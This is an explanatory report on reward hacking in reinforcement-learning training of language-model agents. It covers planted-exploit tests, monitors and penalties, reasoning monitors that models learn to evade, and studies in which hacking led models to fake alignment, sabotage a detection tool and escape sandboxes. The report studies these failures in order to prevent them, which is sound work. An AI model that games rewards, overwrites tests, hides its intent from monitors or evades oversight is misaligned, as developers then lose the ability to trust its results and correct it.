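The method adds several model calls per task before training, and an error by the quality judge can put a bad criterion into the rubric. One model played every role except the grader, so faults that it doesn't recognise will probably remain. Yang and colleagues tested only single answers. For agents, the attacker would have to produce whole runs with real tool calls, so that the attack tests the verifiers and logs as well as the rubric.

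### Planting exploits to see who uses them

These tests look for flaws that the designer doesn't know about, so someone has to judge whether each success was a hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, published in May, avoid this by planting flaws themselves. They add a simulated file system to text games, hide an exploit in it, and have a program flag any run that uses it. There are four kinds:

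- a hidden file containing the solution
- a bug in the game's code, such as a Tower of Hanoi that lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one
- a file containing the opponent's instructions
- a file whose contents the game adds to what the opponent reads

Twelve models played 21 games, three times in a row for each attempt. On average, 17.2% of attempts included a hack, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model used one kind of exploit poorly predicted how often it used the others. Gemma 4, for example, never opened a hidden solution but used the bugs in 36% of attempts. Hacking generally rose as the games got harder. Instructions that explicitly forbade hacking reduced it but didn't stop it.

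Roth and colleagues also had models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. Three models hacked in this test, with 20 attempts each. They often took several games to find the solution file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the model remembers where the answers are. Either way, an agent that finds a shortcut early in a long run will probably use it for the rest of that run. The test took place within one context and without training, so it doesn't show that the habit would carry over to new runs.

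Planting an exploit shows how readily the starting policy takes shortcuts that training could then reinforce. Suppose the untrained coding agent opens a planted file of test answers in 10% of its runs. About 57% of groups of eight runs will contain at least one such run, so the agent would start earning reward from a similar accidental leak almost immediately.

The program detects only the exploits that Roth and colleagues planted, so a low rate doesn't mean the environment has no others. An agent might also open the file while exploring, or trigger a bug by mistake.

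### What a clean result can't prove

One bad run that beats an honest one proves that a reward is flawed. Passing every test proves much less, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, explain why. They call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy prefers one and the true reward prefers the other. Their main theorem applies under these conditions:

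- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The reward depends only on the current state and action.
- The policy chooses its action from the current state alone, possibly at random.
- The set of possible policies contains an open set. Roughly, there is some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set.

Under the theorem, a proxy is then unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A true reward that gives every policy the same score is a trivial exception. Limiting the set to near-optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state, doesn't help, because both sets still contain an open set.

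The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum:

expected reward = Σ reward(state, action) × expected visits(state, action)

Later visits count for less if the reward is discounted. The proxy and the true reward weight the same visits differently. Unless they rank every policy alike, some small change in the visits raises the total under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set of policies includes policies that make that change.

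The result is different for a finite list of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean three rooms of equal value. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Rewarding it for only the attic isn't safe, because cleaning the attic then earns more reward than cleaning both other rooms, even though it is worth less.

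Even the safe version can be exploited when the robot acts at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else earns 0.6 under the two-room reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen earns 0, although the second robot does more useful work. A language-model agent also acts at random, and training adjusts its probabilities gradually. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent exactly, because a model with a fixed number of parameters can't produce every possible combination of probabilities, but we shouldn't expect that limitation to make a reward safe.

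Training may also never find the hack in a hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, because it counts every reversal, however small, including cases that training is very unlikely to reach. They advise limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a trained policy before deploying it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition with a more useful threshold. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than a reference policy, such as typical human behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for its repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

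The natural baseline for the export agent is the model before training. If that model fixed 30% of bugs and the trained agent fixes 25%, the agent has hacked the reward, however high its reward score. Tests on handwritten runs can't measure this, because it requires training the agent for a while and comparing it with the starting model on an evaluation that never counts towards the reward.

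## Detecting and correcting reward hacking during training

A reward that passes every test on handwritten runs can still fail as the policy changes during training, so developers have to keep checking it. Total reward is a poor indicator of hacking because it rises both when the agent improves and when it successfully exploits the reward.

### What to watch

Plotting each reward term separately shows which terms the gains come from. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies of famous people. The reward added up the share of claims that were true, the number of claims (with full marks for 15) and a judge's score for quality, minus a small penalty for overly simple writing. One version weighted the three parts equally, and another doubled the weight on the number of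 claims.

| Part of the reward | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with double weight on the number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Share of claims that are true | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

With the doubled weight, the training reward rose from 1.26 to 2.42 while the share of true claims fell by half. Biographies grew from four or five claims to about 14, and the Wikipedia text used for checking supported very few of them. The total recalculated with equal weights also rose, from 0.96 to 1.46, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

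The developer also needs a gold check, a stronger or hidden evaluation that never counts towards the reward. This can be a stronger judge for rubrics or hidden tests for code. If the developer already knows about a loophole, the best check is a copy of the tasks with the loophole closed. Wong and colleagues did this for coding tasks in which the model could overwrite the tests.

Run length and tool-call counts are very easy to log, and they revealed the problem with the video-editing agent that ran out of budget. In two of Wong and colleagues' coding runs that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, answers suddenly grew until all of them hit the length limit. One of these runs had no loophole to exploit, so a jump in length shows that something is wrong with the training, but not necessarily that the agent is cheating.

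Some faults can be found only by reading the runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers, which would have looked like progress on a plot of the honesty score.

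People can't read every run, so a model has to do most of the reading. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, model judges and a check for edited test files as ways to detect hacking on coding tasks. The judges were very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Locating hacking within a run is harder. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026), a judge marked hacking in roughly sentence-length pieces of agent runs. Its F1 score against human labels, which combines precision and recall, was 0.784 out of 1.

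Screening transcripts with a simple scan first reduces the compute needed to review them. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the real internet, it first scanned for clues such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged, about 2% of the total.

The table lists common patterns and where to look first. Each pattern is a clue, and only reading some runs can confirm the fault.

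| Pattern | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One term rises while another falls | The rising term is too easy to earn or has too much weight | Read the runs that score highest on that term |
| Every term rises, but the gold check stalls or falls | The verifier or judge accepts bad work, or the reward leaves something out | Compare both evaluations on the same runs |
| The pass rate jumps within a few steps, including on tasks that always failed before | The policy has found an exploit that works on many tasks | Read the newly successful runs |
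| Runs or tool calls keep growing while the outcome stalls | The agent can collect a step bonus repeatedly | Score a run that repeats the step many times |
| Runs become very short and violations fall | A penalty outweighs the outcome term | Compare the rewards for an empty run and an honest failure |
| A monitor flags fewer runs, but the gold check doesn't improve | The policy has learned to evade the monitor | Have a person read some runs that the monitor passed |

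### Acting on a monitor's verdict

Once a monitor flags reward hacking, the developer has to decide how to respond. Wong and colleagues compared several options on their coding tasks, with ten training runs for each. Without a monitor, the model learned to overwrite the tests in all ten runs.

The experiments tested two kinds of monitor. One was a model judge, Qwen3-235B, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it writes). A flagged answer either lost a fixed amount of reward, lost an amount proportional to the monitor's score, or was left out of the update.

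With either monitor, a fixed penalty equal to the reward for passing the tests didn't stop most runs from learning to hack. When the loophole was closed, the models trained against the judge solved only slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

Simulated monitors, which took the correct verdicts and reversed some at random, did better than real monitors of similar accuracy. An answer earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and the penalty was 3. If the model honestly solves 35% of problems and the monitor is right 90% of the time, the expected rewards are:

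- hacking: 3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- an honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work therefore earns more reward. At 70% accuracy, hacking earns more, with 1.4 against 0.65 for honest work. If the model solves a share s of the problems, the break-even accuracy is 1 − s/2, or about 83% here. On problems the model never solves, only a perfect monitor removes the advantage of hacking. Doubling the penalty would lower the break-even accuracy to about 66%, but an honest attempt would then earn a negative reward on average.

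This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random, but real monitors repeat the same mistakes, and a policy can learn them. During training against the judge, the share of hacks followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly less accurate when either feature was present, although it was instructed not to trust explanations in the answer. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell, by 30% to 34%, so a second judge is not an independent check.

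A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training. Qwen3-235B and a more capable model, GLM 5.1, scored 85.7% and 85.2% as judges on the same validation set, but policies trained against them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of the test problems, respectively.

Policies evaded the probes in two stages. They first found hacks that the probes failed to recognise, and then their internal activations shifted in ways that lowered the probes' scores. Training never adjusted the model directly against the probes, so the reward alone was enough to cause this shift. A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs of the same environment suppressed hacking much better, but the activations still shifted in runs with new random seeds.

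Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more reliably, while a penalty of half the correctness reward barely reduced it. But with a proportional penalty of up to twice the correctness reward, 40% of the probe runs collapsed into answers that made no attempt at the problem. Here the monitor's false alarms cause the inaction trap. When a group consists mostly of honest attempts that failed and that the monitor wrongly penalises, a trivial answer that escapes the penalty gets the highest reward, and the update reinforces it.

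Dropping flagged answers from the update avoids punishing honest answers flagged by mistake. When probes did the flagging, this also stopped the shift in activations, although the policy still found hacks that the probe missed. It gave no benefit when judges did the flagging. Hacking can break out even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues removed every answer that met their definition of hacking, and it still broke out in four of ten runs. Their definition covered only answers that overwrote the tests and had no correct solution. Answers that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests stayed in and earned full reward, so the update kept reinforcing overwriting.

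Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. On a set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the biographies and to medical questions, where the hack was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. They used easier problems, a lower threshold for flagging, and either a stronger judge or a probe that removed flagged answers. On the medical questions, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The probe achieved this even though it wrongly flagged 48% of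 clean answers in validation, because a false flag only removed an answer from the update.

On the biographies, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the share of true claims reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 for the model trained with equal weights. The improved probe cut hacking by only 9 points. No method removed hacking in every environment without some loss of ability. All the experiments used one small model that wrote no reasoning, and the researchers knew each loophole in advance.

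### Why penalising stated reasoning can hide the problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often reveals an intention to cheat. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a monitor that read the reasoning caught far more hacks than one that saw only the agent's actions. OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The agent cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

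Penalizing flagged reasoning can teach an agent to hide its cheating. Suppose a successful cheat earns a reward of 1 and flagged reasoning brings a penalty of 1. An agent that states its plan to cheat gets 0, while one that cheats without mentioning it gets 1. An honest attempt gets 1 only if it succeeds, so on a hard task the silent cheat usually gets the highest advantage. The agent can avoid the penalty by changing its words, which is easier than changing how it gets the result. OpenAI recommended against strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

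A developer may also apply such pressure by accident. Anthropic found that misconfigured training code had let some runs train on the model's reasoning and added technical safeguards against this.

A model's reasoning can become misleading even if no reward is based on it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026), Yan and Hewitt trained three models with rewards that contradicted the instructions, such as a reward for exceeding a stated word limit. These models met the definition of hacking in 87% of their answers, compared with 5% for control models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacked answers. On the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times too much.

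Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model reasons about what its prompt mentions, while training shapes its output separately. They therefore put a description of the actual reward in the prompt. To write it, they give a language model a sample of high- and low-reward runs, ask it to infer what the reward favours, and keep the description that most helps an untrained model score well. Training with this description in the prompt raised two measures of how well a monitor worked by 24 and 42 percentage points. The method makes hacking visible but doesn't remove the incentive to hack.

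A common training penalty, which keeps a policy close to its reference model, may have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom found in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that this penalty made one model more likely to hack while its reasoning described an honest solution. A plausible reason is that the penalty applies to every change in the text, so training changes the action that earns the reward and leaves the reasoning mostly unchanged.

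Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that monitors' predictions improved on three safety benchmarks when training was limited in how far it could change which outputs follow from a given line of reasoning.

Even readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors on records of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems, and the monitor that relied on the model's reasoning missed the attack. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Monitors therefore need to check the reasoning against the logged actions.

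### What unchecked hacking can lead to

Reward hacking on a few coding tasks can change how a model behaves elsewhere. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025. Researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments where cheating worked. The model then considered harmful goals, cooperated with fictional criminals and pretended to be aligned. When researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it built a weak detection tool. Further training with human feedback made it behave well in chat but not in programming work.

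The instructions given during training strongly affected how far hacking spread to other misbehaviour. When the prompt said that hacking was allowed, the model still hacked, but the other misbehaviour fell sharply. Strict warnings against hacking made the other misbehaviour worse. The researchers' explanation is that a model that hacks against instructions learns to break rules in general, while one that hacks with permission learns only to hack.

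Independent replications agree only in part. In *Shallow Beliefs*, misbehaviour rose as hacking began, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Instructions that permitted hacking kept misbehaviour close to the level of the non-hacking models. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that described hacking as acceptable did not keep misbehaviour low, although the model then expressed approval of hacking when questioned. After learning to hack, it had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that hadn't seen the documents.

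Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models that consistently hacked their rewards, but how much they misbehaved in other ways varied. In four of the most affected runs in which the prompt described the hacks, the average misalignment score was only 4.0% to 6.4%, although one model framed a colleague for misconduct in 27% of the tests designed to tempt it. They found no measurable benefit from instructions that permitted hacking. Reward hacking therefore risks leading to other misbehaviour, but the size of the risk seems to depend on the model and the training setup.

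In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment in which it trained a model on 80 of its own production environments. It chose environments that a model had hacked in a real training run or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems, much as OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. It also tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

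The misbehaviour appeared mainly when the model had a clear grader or could earn a high score by misbehaving. Elsewhere the model seemed aligned, so a developer who tests only ordinary conversation could miss the problem. The environments were deliberately chosen to be bad, so the experiment shows what concentrated hacking can do, not what a typical training run produces.

### Repairs, in order of preference

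The best repair is to fix or remove the task, because this takes away the reason to cheat. During one OpenAI training run, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all the environments. The hacking rate dropped steeply each time the team patched the bugs that allowed them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, training on a version of the environment with its loopholes closed produced neither hacking nor the rise in misbehaviour.

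Fixing tasks at scale is slow. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as hackable rewards and broken tasks, and let those back in only after repair. Its teams had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Automated audits may help. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped past exploits into eight recurring kinds of flaw and built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to search benchmarks for them.

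A policy that has learned an exploit may keep using it after the environment is fixed, so Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared instead of continuing training in the corrected environments.

If the task is sound, the next step is to correct the faulty reward term. The biography reward, for example, counted every claim, true or false. Counting only true claims should remove the incentive to invent claims, though Wong and colleagues didn't test this.

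Lowering the weight is quicker and sometimes enough. The two biography models differed only in the weight on the number of claims, and the one with equal weights ended with more than four times the share of true claims. Lowering the weight works when the term measures something useful but counts for too much, but not when the agent can satisfy the term without doing the task, as with the brevity reward in the maths experiments.

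Filtering comes next, because it gives the policy less information about the monitor than a penalty does. The filter should remove near misses, such as any answer that touches the tests, as well as full hacks. Filtering shrinks the groups, so each update has fewer runs to learn from.

A penalty is the stronger option if hacking continues despite filtering. It needs a capable judge that reads what the agent did, and the developer has to watch for the agent evading the judge or collapsing into empty answers. The penalty shouldn't depend on the agent's stated reasoning.

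Reframing the instructions comes last because it limits the damage from hacking without preventing it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained with a prompt that pointed to the loophole exploited it nearly 100% of the time. Once the researchers removed that prompt, hacking almost disappeared. But a policy that hacks nearly every training task gets little training in the real skill, and the result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. Anthropic uses permissive instructions in its real training as a backstop for hacks it fails to detect.

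The advice is different for a model that has finished training. Meek and colleagues found that adding a written set of principles against hacking to such a model's prompt reduced hacking. Strict warnings do harm during training, when the model is repeatedly rewarded for ignoring them.

### Where released models stand

In Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, at 0.8%. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

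Because the tests cover finished models, we can't use the rates to rank reward designs. A low rate might come from better environments, separate training in honesty, or test scenarios that resemble tasks the developer had already fixed. The companies haven't published enough about their training to separate these causes.

Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to 0% because, as TechRadar reports, agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent with 100 independent chances a day and a 0.8% probability of taking each one would cheat at least once on about 55% of days.
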